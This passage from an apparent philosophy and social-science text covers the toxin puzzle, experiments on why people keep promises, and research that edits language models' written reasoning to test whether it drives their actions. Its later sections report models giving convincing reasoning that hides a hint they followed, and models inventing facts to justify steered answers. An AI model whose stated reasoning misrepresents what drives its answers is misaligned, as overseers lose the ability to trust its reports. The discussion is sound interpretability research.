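According to *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers accept that Ruth would fail, at least if she is an ordinary rational person who tries to form the intention just by deciding. They disagree about why. Semerani (2025), in *Intentions, action, and reasons*, discusses the proposal that the prize isn't a genuine reason for intending, because it counts in favour of being in a certain state of mind and not in favour of the action. Kavka thinks it is a genuine reason, which makes the case puzzling.

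### The case for drinking

The philosopher David Gauthier thinks Ruth should form the intention and then drink the toxin. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) begins with an example adapted from David Hume, in which one farmer's crops ripen a week before another's. Each would do better if they harvested together, but the second farmer will help only if he expects help in return. The first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once he has received help, he will gain nothing by returning it. If he always decides by asking what will be best for him from then on, he can't sincerely assure his neighbour that he will help, and he ends up harvesting alone.

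Gauthier concludes that this way of deciding is mistaken. In his view, a method of deliberating is rational if using it makes a person's life go as well as possible, including the benefits of the commitments it allows her to make. She should therefore carry out a commitment if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never made it.

Suppose a million dollars is worth 100 to Ruth and a day's illness would take away 5. When the afternoon comes, she can have 95 by drinking or 100 by not drinking, and Kavka thinks this comparison determines what is rational for her to do. Gauthier defends drinking by comparing the 95 with the 0 she would have had without the commitment. She can't plan to get 100, since planning not to drink would prevent her from having the intention that earns the money. The philosopher Edward McClennen also defends sticking to a plan in this way, which he calls resolute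 choice.

Gauthier also supports his answer by imagining Ruth tied to a couch overnight, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. If this would convince the billionaire, it would be worth her while, but he argues that it would surely be better still to make up her mind to drink and get a good night's sleep. Kavka could agree that this would be better but deny that it is possible. Tying Ruth down works by removing her choice in the morning, whereas if she relies on making up her mind, she can still choose not to drink.

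Parfit (2001) argues in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that a disposition's usefulness does not make it rational to act on it. In his example, two people on a desert island can read each other's intentions. The first trains himself to ignore threats so that the second will gain nothing by making them. In a momentary lapse, the second threatens to blow them both up unless the first hands over a coconut. Parfit thinks the first was sensible to train himself this way, but that it would be absurd for him to die for a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational, but later revised his view.

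Gauthier's 1994 test handles some similar cases well. Carrying out a threat that has failed usually leaves a person worse off than if she had never made it, so the test rules this out unless the threat was part of a policy that has benefited her overall. Drinking the toxin passes the test, since Ruth gains from the whole arrangement. But Parfit's example shows that a disposition can be worth having even if some of the acts it leads to are irrational. Gauthier needs a further argument that drinking the toxin isn't one of those acts, and his complaint that Kavka's kind of rationality costs people money doesn't provide one. Levy's *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* also rejects Gauthier's argument, along with the suggestion that Ruth should drink because she has in effect promised herself to.

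### Why nobody can simply set an intention

Gauthier and Kavka agree on more than it seems. Gauthier also says that Ruth can form the intention only if she thinks that drinking the toxin won't be irrational when the time comes. They disagree about whether the prize can affect what she has reason to do. For Kavka, it affects only what she wishes she intended:

prize → wish to intend

reasons to drink → intention → drinking

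For someone who accepts Gauthier's view of rationality, there is a single chain:

prize → reasons to drink → intention → drinking

In both cases, Ruth can choose what she says, but she can't choose her intention in the same way. Her intention depends on what she takes to be her reasons for the action, and she can change it only by changing those. A hypnotist might carry out do(I = 1) on her, just as an imaginary neuroscientist might install an intention to exercise, but she can't do this to herself by an effort of will. Someone who pays people to form intentions, without a brain scanner to check them, should therefore expect many insincere declarations.

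In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele considers what would follow if a prize could directly produce the intention to drink the toxin. If Ruth saw no reason to drink, formed the intention for the money, and then acted on it, she would drink the toxin intentionally but not for any reason. Many philosophers have defined an intentional action as one that a person does for a reason, and her case would be a counterexample to that definition.

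A resolute drinker would also be an unusually clear case of an intention causing an action. If Ruth forgot overnight that she had intended to cycle, she might still cycle, because she would still want the exercise. But if she forgot that she had intended to drink the toxin, she wouldn't drink it. The million dollars would already be in her account, and her only reason to make herself ill was the commitment she made at midnight.

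The contract also forbids her to promise anyone else that she will drink the toxin. A promise to someone who wouldn't release her could give her a reason to drink that still held in the afternoon, and she could then easily form the intention.

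## Promises in dictator and trust games

A promise could get Ruth to drink the toxin only if people sometimes keep promises that no longer benefit them. Economists study such promises with games in which keeping a promise costs money, nobody can punish a player for breaking it, and the players never deal with each other again. In 2006 Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg reported that players who promised to cooperate in one such game did so more often than players who made no promise.

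In one trust game, the first player chooses whether to rely on the second. If he doesn't, the game ends and each gets $5. If he does, the second player can take $14 and leave him nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that pays him $12 unless it comes up one. Rolling costs her $4 and is worth $10 to him on average, so he gains by relying on her if she is more likely than not to roll. If he ends up with nothing, he can't tell whether she broke her word or the die came up one.

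Before the other player chose, the decider could write him a message, and many deciders wrote that they would roll. The message is cheap talk, and unlike "I will hunt stag", a promise to roll gives the sender no selfish reason to keep it. Senders in Charness's prisoner's dilemma usually broke their word, but they had only marked a form. When Charness and Dufwenberg later gave players a ready-made promise to send, it also had little effect, so it may matter that people choose their own words.

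### Three paths from a promise to cooperation

A promise could predict cooperation in at least three ways:

promise → feeling bound → cooperation

promise → what the decider thinks her partner expects → cooperation

promise ← cooperative disposition → cooperation

Economists call the top path the commitment explanation. The decider wants to keep her word, whatever her partner expects. In the expectation explanation, she knows her promise has raised his hopes and would feel guilty about disappointing him. The mediator is a second-order belief, her belief about what he expects, as it was for the hunters. In the selection explanation, people who were going to cooperate anyway are more willing to promise, and promising doesn't change what they do.

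Charness and Dufwenberg favoured the expectation explanation. Messages raised deciders' second-order beliefs, and deciders who thought their partners expected them to roll were more likely to do so. But a cooperative person who thinks others can predict her behaviour will also believe that her partner expects her to roll. Her belief would then follow from her disposition and have no effect on her choice.

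Allowing messages doesn't by itself separate the first two paths, because it changes promises and beliefs together. In Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), allowing messages raised the share of deciders who rolled from 51 to 74 per cent. Deciders' average estimate of how confident their partners were that they would roll also rose, from 0.45 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Changing the partner after the promise

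Vanberg's main experiment separated a promise from the expectations that go with it. The 192 participants, students in Jena, played eight rounds and never met the same person twice. They played a dictator game, in which one person alone decides what both receive. The decider's options were the same as in the trust game, but in euros, and her partner had no choice to make. Each round went as follows:

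1. Two players exchanged short messages, two each, without knowing which of them would decide. Most promised each other to roll.
2. The computer chose one of them as the decider.
3. In half of the pairs, the computer replaced the decider's partner with someone from another pair. It told the decider but not the partner. She could read her new partner's earlier conversation, and so find out whether somebody else had promised him to roll.
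4. She chose whether to roll, while her partner guessed what she would do.
5. She then guessed his guess, and earned 50 cents if she was right.

A partner doesn't know whether he has a new decider, so his expectations can depend only on what his original partner told him. A decider who dislikes disappointing people should therefore roll as often for a new partner who received a promise from someone else as for a partner she made a promise to herself. If she cares about keeping her word, she should roll more often for the partner she gave it to.

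| Decider's situation | Rolled | Average second-order belief |
|---|---|---|
| Promised, same partner | 73% | 0.80 |
| Promised, new partner with a promise from someone else | 54% | 0.76 |
| Promised, new partner with no promise | 52% | 0.62 |
| Made no promise, same partner | 52% | 0.60 |
| Made no promise, new partner with a promise from someone else | 54% | 0.70 |
| Made no promise, new partner with no promise | 56% | 0.58 |

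Deciders who had promised rolled much more often for their own partners than for new partners who had equally good reason to expect it. Their second-order beliefs differed only slightly between the two cases (0.80 against 0.76), and the difference was not statistically significant. Among deciders with new partners, beliefs differed more (0.76 against 0.62), but behaviour hardly differed. Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep promises for their own sake. He added that guilt may still motivate them, but that it would come from breaking an obligation, not from disappointing someone's expectations.

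Vanberg randomised whether a decider who had made a promise then faced the person she had promised, though not whether she made the promise. This rules out selection as the explanation of the main result, because chance decided which promisers kept their partners, so the two groups should have been equally cooperative by disposition.

Comparing people who promised with people who didn't is less safe, because they chose whether to promise. In the table, however, 54 per cent of deciders with new partners rolled, both among those who had made a promise and among those who hadn't. If promises mainly marked out cooperative people, those who had promised should have rolled more often. Selection therefore seems to have been weak in this experiment, perhaps because 79 per cent of players promised, so promising revealed little about them.

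The figures also limit how many kept promises the obligation can explain. If being paired with the person she promised never makes a decider less likely to roll, then 54 per cent of those who promised would have rolled even for a new partner, and about 20 per cent rolled only because they owed it to the person they had promised. That 20 per cent is roughly a quarter of the deciders who kept their promises.

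### Keeping the promise and changing the expectation

Switching partners separates the decider from both her promise and the expectation she created. She may mind disappointing a person who relied on her own words, but not a stranger whose hopes someone else raised. This version of the expectation explanation predicts Vanberg's main result as well as the commitment explanation does. Testing it requires leaving the promise in place and changing only what the partner expects.

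Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, ran an experiment with 280 students in Los Angeles. The decider first sent her partner a message, and he chose whether to stay in the game. One of two random devices then determined whether she could give him anything. The reliable device allowed her to give with probability 5/6, and the unreliable one with probability 1/6. Both players knew which device was in use, but only the decider learned whether she could give before she made her choice.

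A decider who could give might therefore face a partner with high or low expectations, although her promise and her options were the same. A partner who trusted her to give the full $12 would expect $10 on average with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one. Each decider made a separate choice for each device, in case she turned out to be able to give. Those who had promised gave an average of $7.08 with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one. Among those who had sent other messages or none, the device made no significant difference.

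This supports the expectation explanation, but the effect is small given how much the device changed what a partner could reasonably expect. Asking each decider about both devices may also have made her feel she should answer differently for each. Ederer and Stremitzer propose that people respond to another person's expectations only if they have made a promise that supports those expectations. They acknowledge that selection could produce the same pattern, because people who promise may already be more sensitive to expectations.

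Deciders who promised gave $2.16 more on average than those who did not. That difference combines all three paths, and only the 60-cent difference between the devices is clearly due to expectations. The rest can't simply be attributed to commitment, because promises were not randomly assigned.

Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018) changed expectations by a different method in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*. They repeated Vanberg's experiment with 192 students in Rome, but after the players had exchanged messages, the researchers told them that the chance of a switch of partners was either 25 or 75 per cent. People who had received promises had higher expectations when they were likely to keep the partner who had made the promise, and the deciders anticipated this.

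| | Switch unlikely (25%) | Switch likely (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average second-order belief of deciders who promised | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Rolled for the partner they had promised | 51% | 58% |
| Rolled for a new partner with a promise from someone else | 47% | 28% |
| Rolled for a new partner with no promise | 24% | 27% |

All the percentages are for deciders who had made a promise. Higher expectations did not make them more likely to keep it, and if anything they kept it slightly less often. This counts against Ederer and Stremitzer's version of the expectation explanation. When a switch was likely, deciders rolled about twice as often for the partner they had promised as for a new partner whom someone else had promised, as the commitment explanation predicts. When a switch was unlikely, the difference almost disappeared.

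The oddest result is that when a switch was unlikely, deciders with new partners did respond to hopes raised by another player, rolling for 47 per cent of the partners who had received a promise and 24 per cent of those who hadn't. So expectations seemed to matter for other people's promises but not for the decider's own, nearly the reverse of what Ederer and Stremitzer found. Some of this may be chance, since the two groups contained only 47 and 21 decisions. The evidence for commitment is also uneven, because the difference when a switch was likely held only in the last four of the eight rounds.

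### When only one player can promise

Three of the same four researchers later ran an experiment with 226 students in Rome that added Vanberg's switch to Charness and Dufwenberg's original trust game. Only the decider could send a message, and only one. Her partner read it and chose whether to rely on her. The computer then replaced half of the partners and again told only the deciders.

Deciders who had made a promise rolled 74 per cent of the time for their own partners and 70 per cent of the time for new partners who had received a promise from someone else. This difference is too small to support the commitment explanation. When the new partner had received no promise, the figure fell to 59 per cent. Second-order beliefs followed the same pattern, at 70, 67 and 54 per cent. In this game, deciders seem to have cared about what their partners expected, regardless of who had raised the expectation,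 which is the opposite of what Vanberg found.

The researchers suggest that the two games create different obligations. In Vanberg's game, either player might become the decider and the players talk back and forth, so each can promise to roll if the other does. Breaking that promise breaks an agreement. When messages go only one way, the partner promises nothing in return, so there is no agreement to break. A decider in Vanberg's game might also want to roll only for someone who would have rolled for her, a motive that probably matters little when her partner could never have been the decider.

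This is plausible, and it would mean the two experiments don't really conflict. But the experiments differ in several ways, so a direct test would keep the game the same and change only whether the partner can answer. The bargain also doesn't explain why deciders in the earlier Roman experiment, which allowed messages both ways, favoured their own partners only when a switch was likely.

The one-way experiment contains stronger evidence of selection than Vanberg's. Deciders who had made no promise and kept their original partners rolled in 29 per cent of cases. Those who had promised one partner but were then paired with another who had received no promise rolled in 59 per cent. In both groups, the partner had relied on the decider without receiving a promise from anyone, and second-order beliefs were almost the same, at 55 and 54 per cent. Neither a debt to the current partner nor that partner's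 expectations can account for the gap of 30 percentage points.

Two explanations remain. The deciders who promised may have been more cooperative people, or writing a promise may have changed how they behaved even towards someone who never saw it.

### Promises that never arrive

Ismayilov and Potters (2012), in *Promises as Commitments*, at first concluded that people feel bound by a promise they have written, even if it is never delivered. They ran the trust game in Tilburg with handwritten messages and, for a randomly chosen half of the deciders, replaced the message with a blank sheet. Each decider knew whether her message had arrived. Among deciders whose messages were not delivered, those who had written a promise still rolled more often than those who had not.

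In *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, Ismayilov and Potters (2015) added a control group whose members could write about sport, music or the weather but not about the game. If promises bind the people who make them, deciders in this group, who couldn't make promises, should cooperate less than deciders who could.

| | Message arrived | Message did not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Free to promise, and promised | 54% rolled | 35% rolled |
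| Free to promise, but didn't | 42% rolled | 14% rolled |
| All who were free to promise | 51% rolled | 28% rolled |
| Not allowed to promise | 52% rolled | 45% rolled |

Deciders who couldn't promise cooperated at least as much as those who could. Ismayilov and Potters therefore concluded that promises don't make people trustworthy, and that cooperative people are more likely to send them. A cooperative disposition would then cause both the promise and the cooperation, playing the same role as Ruth's habit.

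Forbidding everyone in the control group to promise is an intervention on the opportunity to promise, not on the promise itself, so it shows the average effect of having that opportunity. That average could be zero even if promising affects people, as the two economists acknowledge. Someone who could have promised and chose not to may feel free to keep the money, while someone who promised feels obliged to share it. Those effects could cancel out, as the effects of Ruth's resolve did. The control group also had only 43 deciders, too few to rule out a modest benefit from promises.

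Another result suggests that promises weren't the only influence on whether deciders rolled. Deciders who had been free to promise but hadn't were three times as likely to roll when their message arrived as when it didn't. Even among those who had written nothing, four of the seven whose sheet reached their partner rolled, compared with none of the ten whose sheet didn't. Ismayilov and Potters suggest that handing over a sheet of paper may make the other person seem less of a stranger. These groups were small, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

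In *Why do people keep their promises?*, Schwartz, Spires and Young (2018) varied whether promises reached the partner, and found that only those that did affected the people who made them. In a second experiment, some promises reached the partner only after he could no longer act on them. These still had an effect, though a smaller one than promises that arrived in time. A late promise can't have persuaded the partner to take a risk, so people can't be keeping their promises only to repay him for trusting them. But he did learn of the promise, and may have been looking forward to the money.

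In the Tilburg experiment, promises had a clearer effect on the people who received them than on those who made them. When deciders were free to promise, 66 per cent of partners who received a message relied on the decider, compared with 33 per cent when deciders could write only about other things. A promise can therefore make cooperation more common without changing the person who gives it. On average, relying on deciders was just worth the risk after a promise, when they rolled 54 per cent of the time, but not after a message without one, when they rolled 42 per cent of the time.

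### Asking for a promise

If promises bind people, getting more people to promise should produce more cooperation. In *Elicited vs. voluntary promises*, Ismayilov and Potters (2017) let the first player ask the decider for a promise. Most first players asked, and almost all deciders then promised. First players trusted these promises more than voluntary ones, but deciders who promised on request were no more trustworthy than those who volunteered a promise. Deciders overall were also no more trustworthy than in a version without requests, where far fewer promised.

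Asking for a promise comes closer to do(promise = 1) than anything in the other experiments with real money, because it produces promises from people who would not have offered them. The result fits the selection explanation well. Someone who favours the commitment explanation can reply that a promise made on request is weaker. The decider may feel that she had little choice, because refusing would have given the other player a reason not to trust her. The request may therefore produce the words of a promise without the obligation that usually goes with them.

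### Randomising both the promise and the expectation

In *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation*, Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019) asked people to imagine a promise, which avoided the problem of getting them to make one. A shopkeeper offers to sell you something for $100, but you are out of town for three days and he may have other customers. In one version, you promise to buy it when you return. In the other, you say that you plan to buy it but can't promise. You are then told that the shopkeeper thinks there is a 0, 50 or 100 per cent chance that you will buy it from him. Before you get home, you find that another shop sells an equivalent product for $85.

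Each of 783 people recruited online read one of the six versions, chosen at random, and rated how likely they were to go to the cheaper shop. The table shows these ratings converted into the average likelihood of buying from the original shopkeeper, excluding 78 people who misread the story.

| What the buyer said | Shopkeeper sure she won't buy | Shopkeeper thinks 50:50 | Shopkeeper sure she will buy |
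|---|---|---|---|
| Planned to buy, couldn't promise | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Promised to buy | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The left-hand column provides the best evidence for commitment. The shopkeeper is certain that the buyer will let him down, so she can't be worried about disappointing him, yet promising raises the likelihood from 0.10 to 0.37. The top row shows that his expectations matter even without a promise, since the likelihood rises from 0.10 to 0.30. They matter somewhat more after a promise, when the likelihood rises from 0.37 to 0.67. Selection can't explain these differences, because the researchers decided who had promised.

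The left-hand column also bears on a philosophical dispute about why promises bind. Seana Shiffrin holds that a promise gives the other person a right to demand that the speaker keep it, even if that person doesn't expect the speaker to do so. T. M. Scanlon holds that the duty comes from having deliberately led someone to expect something, so a promise that nobody believes creates no duty. Mischkowski and colleagues found that many people feel some obligation to keep a promise even when nobody believes it. This is evidence about people's motives rather than their actual duties, but an explanation of promise-keeping based only on Scanlon's view would omit this sense of obligation.

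The obvious weakness is that the purchases and promises were imaginary, so keeping a promise cost nothing. People may have reported what they think a decent person would do. As with Nisbett and Wilson's job applicant, a theory that everyone shares could produce these averages. Showing each person only one version makes it harder for them to guess what the researchers were testing, but doesn't remove this problem. In the experiments with real money, both effects were smaller or less consistent.

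The buyer who made no promise stated a plan but added that she couldn't promise, which warned the shopkeeper not to count on her. The difference between the two rows therefore combines the effect of promising with the effect of refusing to promise. In Vanberg's experiment, an assistant who classified the messages grouped statements of intent with promises. When Ruth said "I will cycle to work tomorrow," she neither promised nor refused to promise. To find out whether such a sentence binds her, an experimenter would need a third group of buyers who said only "I will buy it from you when I get back."

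## Editing a language model's written reasoning before it acts

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each new token from the text so far. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A researcher can stop a model partway, delete or rewrite what it has written, and let it continue, while the question and the model stay the same. This comes much closer to rerunning the same moment than experiments on people can. Experimenters who study promises have to compare different people, because they cannot return a person to the moment before she made a promise, have her say something else, and watch what she does next.

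Editing a language model's written reasoning is an unusually easy way to carry out do(D = d). When Ruth's colleague persuades her to say that she will cycle, she remembers the request, but a model that continues from an edited text has no separate memory of the original. The new sentence may still fit badly with those around it.

Such tests go back to 2023. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Tamera Lanham and colleagues altered models' written reasoning that year to see whether the answers changed accordingly. Also in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added hints to questions and found that models could follow a hint while giving convincing reasoning that didn't mention it.

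### A move that settles before its announcement

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a nine-by-nine maze. At each step the agent, OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-20b, receives a text drawing of the whole maze but no record of its earlier moves. It writes its reasoning and then chooses left, right, up or down. The reasoning is long for such a small decision, with a median of 1,480 tokens.

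The researchers cut the reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions, added words that forced an immediate answer, and read off the probability of each move to find which one the model favoured at that point. The move that the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 over the last quarter. The favoured move changed six times on average, and in the median decision the last change came 49 per cent of the way through the reasoning.

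In 753 of the decisions, the model also wrote a sentence that announced its move as a conclusion, and mentioned no other move afterwards. In all but one of these, the favoured move had settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens. As in Libet's experiments, something connected with the act came before the agent's report of it, but here the earlier measurement also shows which act is coming.

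A choice can be called settled only in hindsight, once it is known that the model didn't favour another move later. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, there was a 9 per cent chance that it would later favour a different one. The timing therefore doesn't show that the choice was beyond influence for the last 523 tokens.

Forcing the model to answer early shows what it would choose without the rest of its reasoning, including any announcement still to come. In nearly every case where the model announced its move, it would already have given the same answer if forced to a few hundred tokens earlier, so it could do without the announcement.

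### Changing the text

Okcu and colleagues then paired the grid from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, in which the model had made a different move. When they forced the model to answer, it gave the move from the second decision an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much reasoning they transplanted. It gave the move it had originally made on the grid only 0.13 to 0.17.

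Besides the announced move, transplanted reasoning can describe where the agent stands on the other grid, so the model may be choosing sensibly for a position it isn't in. Transplanting even the first tenth of the reasoning had this effect, which suggests that text written long before any announcement affects the move. That result is puzzling, because over the first tenth of its ordinary reasoning, the model gave its eventual move a probability of only 0.35. The transplanted decisions may have been unusual, for example by including many moves to the right, which the model often favoured before it had written anything.

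A smaller edit comes closer to testing the announcement itself. The researchers cut the reasoning at 240 points and added a sentence in which the model appears to recheck the grid and conclude that its second choice is the correct move. The table covers the 201 cases in which the model eventually made a different move.

| Probability of the eventual move before the edit | Forced answer switched to the inserted move |
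|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

The inserted sentence always changed the choice when the model was undecided, and usually changed it even when the model was nearly certain. A neutral sentence that named no move changed the choice in only 9.6 per cent of cases, so the interruption alone can't explain the effect.

However, the model had to answer straight after the inserted sentence. With another few hundred tokens, it might have re-examined the grid and returned to its first choice, so these figures don't show how often the sentence would change the agent's actual move. The model might also have been repeating whichever move the text had named last. A sentence that mentions the second choice only to reject it would be a useful further control.

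Okcu and colleagues had much less success when they edited the model's activations instead of its text. Activations are the numbers that the model computes at each token and passes from one layer to the next. The researchers could predict fairly well how decided the model was from its activations at the last twelve tokens before the forced answer. But when they pushed these activations in a direction associated with a particular move, the model chose that move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than after a push in a random direction. When they replaced the activations at all twelve tokens with those from a decision that favoured another move, the model chose that other move in 20.8 per cent of cases at the layer where this worked best.

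Words can affect the move only through the model's activations, so the results don't show that the text, rather than the internal computation, controls the move. An inserted sentence changes activations at every layer from that sentence onwards. The direct edits to activations changed particular layers over a dozen tokens, and the model could still draw on everything earlier in the text. Okcu and colleagues conclude only that those edits don't reliably control the move.

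### Silence and contradiction

The timing evidence and the results from inserted sentences seem to conflict. The model announces its move long after its choice has settled, which suggests that the announcement has no effect. But when researchers insert an announcement, it can change the model's choice, even when the model strongly favours another move.

The two experiments make different comparisons. Cutting the reasoning short compares an announcement with silence, whereas inserting a sentence compares it with the announcement of a different move. Let P be the move that the model favours before any announcement, D the move it announces and M the move it makes. Left to itself, the model announces what it already favours, so D = P. A simple equation for the move is then

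M = D if the model announces a move

M = P if it announces nothing

| Move favoured earlier | Announcement | Move made |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "Right", written by the model | Right |
| Right | None | Right |
| Right | "Left", inserted by researchers | Left |

The equation is too simple, since the inserted sentence failed in more than a third of the most settled cases. But it shows that the results are compatible. The model would have moved right even if it had announced nothing, but it would have moved left if the announcement had been "left", so the announcement is an actual cause of the move by Halpern's definition.

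This could be a case of pre-emption, like Ruth's promise when her sister was ready to hide the car keys. The model would act on its announcement, and its earlier preference would be an unused backup. But the same equation describes a model that ignores its announcement unless it conflicts with the move the model already favours. When the two match, the earlier preference produces the move and the announcement contributes nothing. Deleting or contradicting the announcement can't distinguish these models, since both make the same move in every row of the table. Researchers would have to trace how the model computes its move when it has written the announcement itself.

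The earlier preference also has causes, and some of them may be sentences that the model has already written:

earlier text → favoured move → announcement

Only 37 per cent of decisions settled before the model first named any move as a candidate. In the rest, an early remark such as "perhaps go right" may have helped to settle the choice, and the later announcement may only have repeated that choice. Even when the model hadn't named a move, it had usually written a lot about the grid. About two-thirds of the sentences before the choice settled were about reading the grid, compared with 29 per cent afterwards. So the evidence that the final announcement was unnecessary doesn't show that the reasoning as a whole was unnecessary.

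The model's written reasoning is unlikely to change its favoured move mainly by correcting mistakes about the maze. Okcu and colleagues tested this by repeatedly asking the model whether there was a wall on each side, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Across 682 changes in the favoured move, the correctness of any of these six answers changed only 14 times. In three other decisions, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and walked into it anyway. These results don't rule out mistakes as a cause of the model's bad moves, because it might have answered a direct question correctly without having used that information when choosing.

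### Answers that researchers can predict before the reasoning starts

In the maze, the model's preference usually formed while it was writing, but on easier questions it may have one before it writes a word. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave questions with two possible answers to five models that are small by current standards. They recorded each model's activations just before it began to reason and used them to predict its final answer. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five. A prediction score of 1 means the activations separated the two answers perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

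| Task | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging claims about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The answer was most predictable on tasks where reasoning improved accuracy least. This fits the idea that a model sometimes already has its answer and writes reasoning to go with it, and at other times finds the answer by reasoning.

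Even when a model's activations predict its answer, the answer may still depend on the written reasoning. A teacher can predict that a good student will get a long division right, but the student still needs to do the working. When Cox and colleagues replaced Gemma 2 9B's reasoning about sport with three dots, 52 per cent of its answers changed, although its activations had predicted those answers very well. This was the largest change among the 20 combinations of model and task. In 18 of them, removing the reasoning changed at most a fifth of the answers.

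Replacing the reasoning with a misleading argument generally had a larger effect, and it changed more than half of every model's answers to the anachronism questions. The models barely needed reasoning for these questions, yet they often followed bad reasoning when researchers supplied it. As in the maze, removing the reasoning had little effect compared with contradicting it. Testing only the misleading argument would greatly overestimate how much the models depended on their own reasoning.

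Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model was writing. This flipped answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions, and the reasoning went wrong in two characteristic ways. Sometimes the model made up a fact to support its new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. At other times it stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Two arrangements could produce such results:

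pushed activations → reasoning → answer

reasoning ← pushed activations → answer

In the lower graph, the push that changes the answer also produces the reasoning, just as Ruth composed her sentence to suit a ride she was bound to take. The cases where the conclusion doesn't follow from the stated facts favour this graph, because an answer that came from those facts should fit them. The invented facts are consistent with both graphs. The experiment also can't show that the activations from before the reasoning fixed the answer by themselves, because the researchers kept applying the push throughout the reasoning.

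The same method rarely changed the answers of another model, which was trained specifically to reason at length. This agrees with the weak effect of editing activations in the maze, and it suggests that the results from these five models may not apply to agents that reason for thousands of tokens.

### Steps that later steps depend on

Some problems are hard to solve without intermediate results. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave models lists of facts about invented names, each linking one name to another by some relation. To answer a question, the model had to follow a chain of two to six facts and write down the name it reached at each step.

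In their main test, the researchers left the text unchanged but replaced the activations at one stated name with activations from a second run, in which a changed fact had led the model to write a different name at that step. They could work out in advance what the final answer should be if the model was using the name. In Qwen3-4B, 76.9 per cent of these replacements produced that answer, compared with about 11 per cent when the researchers put the same activations at an unrelated place in the text.

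Evidence of this kind could distinguish a model that acts on its announcement from one that ignores it. The text still contains the model's own step, and the test shows whether the computation at that step carries information to the answer, which it usually did on these problems. The result doesn't transfer directly to the maze, because the model needs an intermediate name for its next step, whereas an announcement may repeat a choice the model has already made.

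When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane rewrote the name in the text instead of replacing activations, the answer changed as predicted in 88.2 per cent of cases. They conclude that editing text overstates how much models rely on their stated steps. That may be right, since a model can respond to an edit in ways it wouldn't respond to its own words. But the gap could also mean that replacing activations is an incomplete intervention. Replacing the activations of the original fact in the question should always change the answer, but it worked only 83 per cent of the time, so the same method can hardly be expected to reach 88.2 per cent on the stated steps.

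The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its stated steps. Replacing activations changed its answer as predicted in 68.4 per cent of cases for chains of two facts, but in only 29.7 per cent for chains of six. Editing the text changed the answer as predicted more often, at every chain length. These results cover only problems that the model had solved correctly in the required format, fewer than half of the total, so they don't show what it was doing when it failed.

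Measuring how much a model's reasoning and answer have in common cannot replace such interventions. Wang and colleagues compared the internal features that were active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after reasoning. The overlap was generally high. They then removed the shared features from the direct answer and measured how far its probability fell. Cases with above-median overlap were only about 8 per cent more likely than average to show an above-median fall. A model's reasoning can therefore involve the same concepts as its answer without those concepts having much effect on the answer.

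### Driving first and explaining afterwards

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, studied driving models that receive camera images and instructions, write some reasoning, and then either name a direction or plot a path as a series of points. When the researchers kept the images the same and replaced the reasoning with a fixed passage that didn't match the scene, the model's score for naming the right direction fell from 72.14 to 11.84 out of 100.

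In a second test, they kept the model's own description of the scene but inverted direction words at random, and the score fell to 16.80. They infer that the model follows the conclusion of its reasoning and isn't just matching words. The test doesn't establish this, because a model that copied the last direction it wrote would fail in the same way.

Both edits had far less effect on the plotted paths. The average error was 1.83 metres with the model's own reasoning, 2.00 metres with the mismatched passage and 1.88 metres with the inverted words. The model seems to base the direction it names largely on its reasoning, but the path it plots mainly on other information, such as the images. If it explained a turn by what it had seen, that explanation might help cause the direction it named but have little effect on the path it plotted.

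A version of the model that wrote no reasoning scored 73.49, slightly better than the version that did, so the collapse in the direction score doesn't mean that the model needed to reason in words. The researchers trained the two versions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the reasoning, but the result resembles those from the maze and from the questions about anachronisms. Written reasoning can strongly influence what a model does even when the model would do just as well without it.

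Lin and colleagues then had the model act first and explain afterwards, so the explanation came too late to affect the action. A model trained on both orders scored 71.71 when it reasoned first and 74.04 when it acted first. This is a good comparison because the same model was used in both cases.

In a separate test with a robot arm, a model trained without explanations succeeded at 62.0 per cent of tasks. Training it to reason before acting raised this to 67.1 per cent, and training it to act and then explain raised it to 69.2 per cent. Practice at explaining actions may have improved the model's later actions, although an explanation given after an action could not have influenced that action. A claim that explanations cause actions has to specify whether it means the action being explained or the model's future actions, which training can change.

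### Penalising what a model writes

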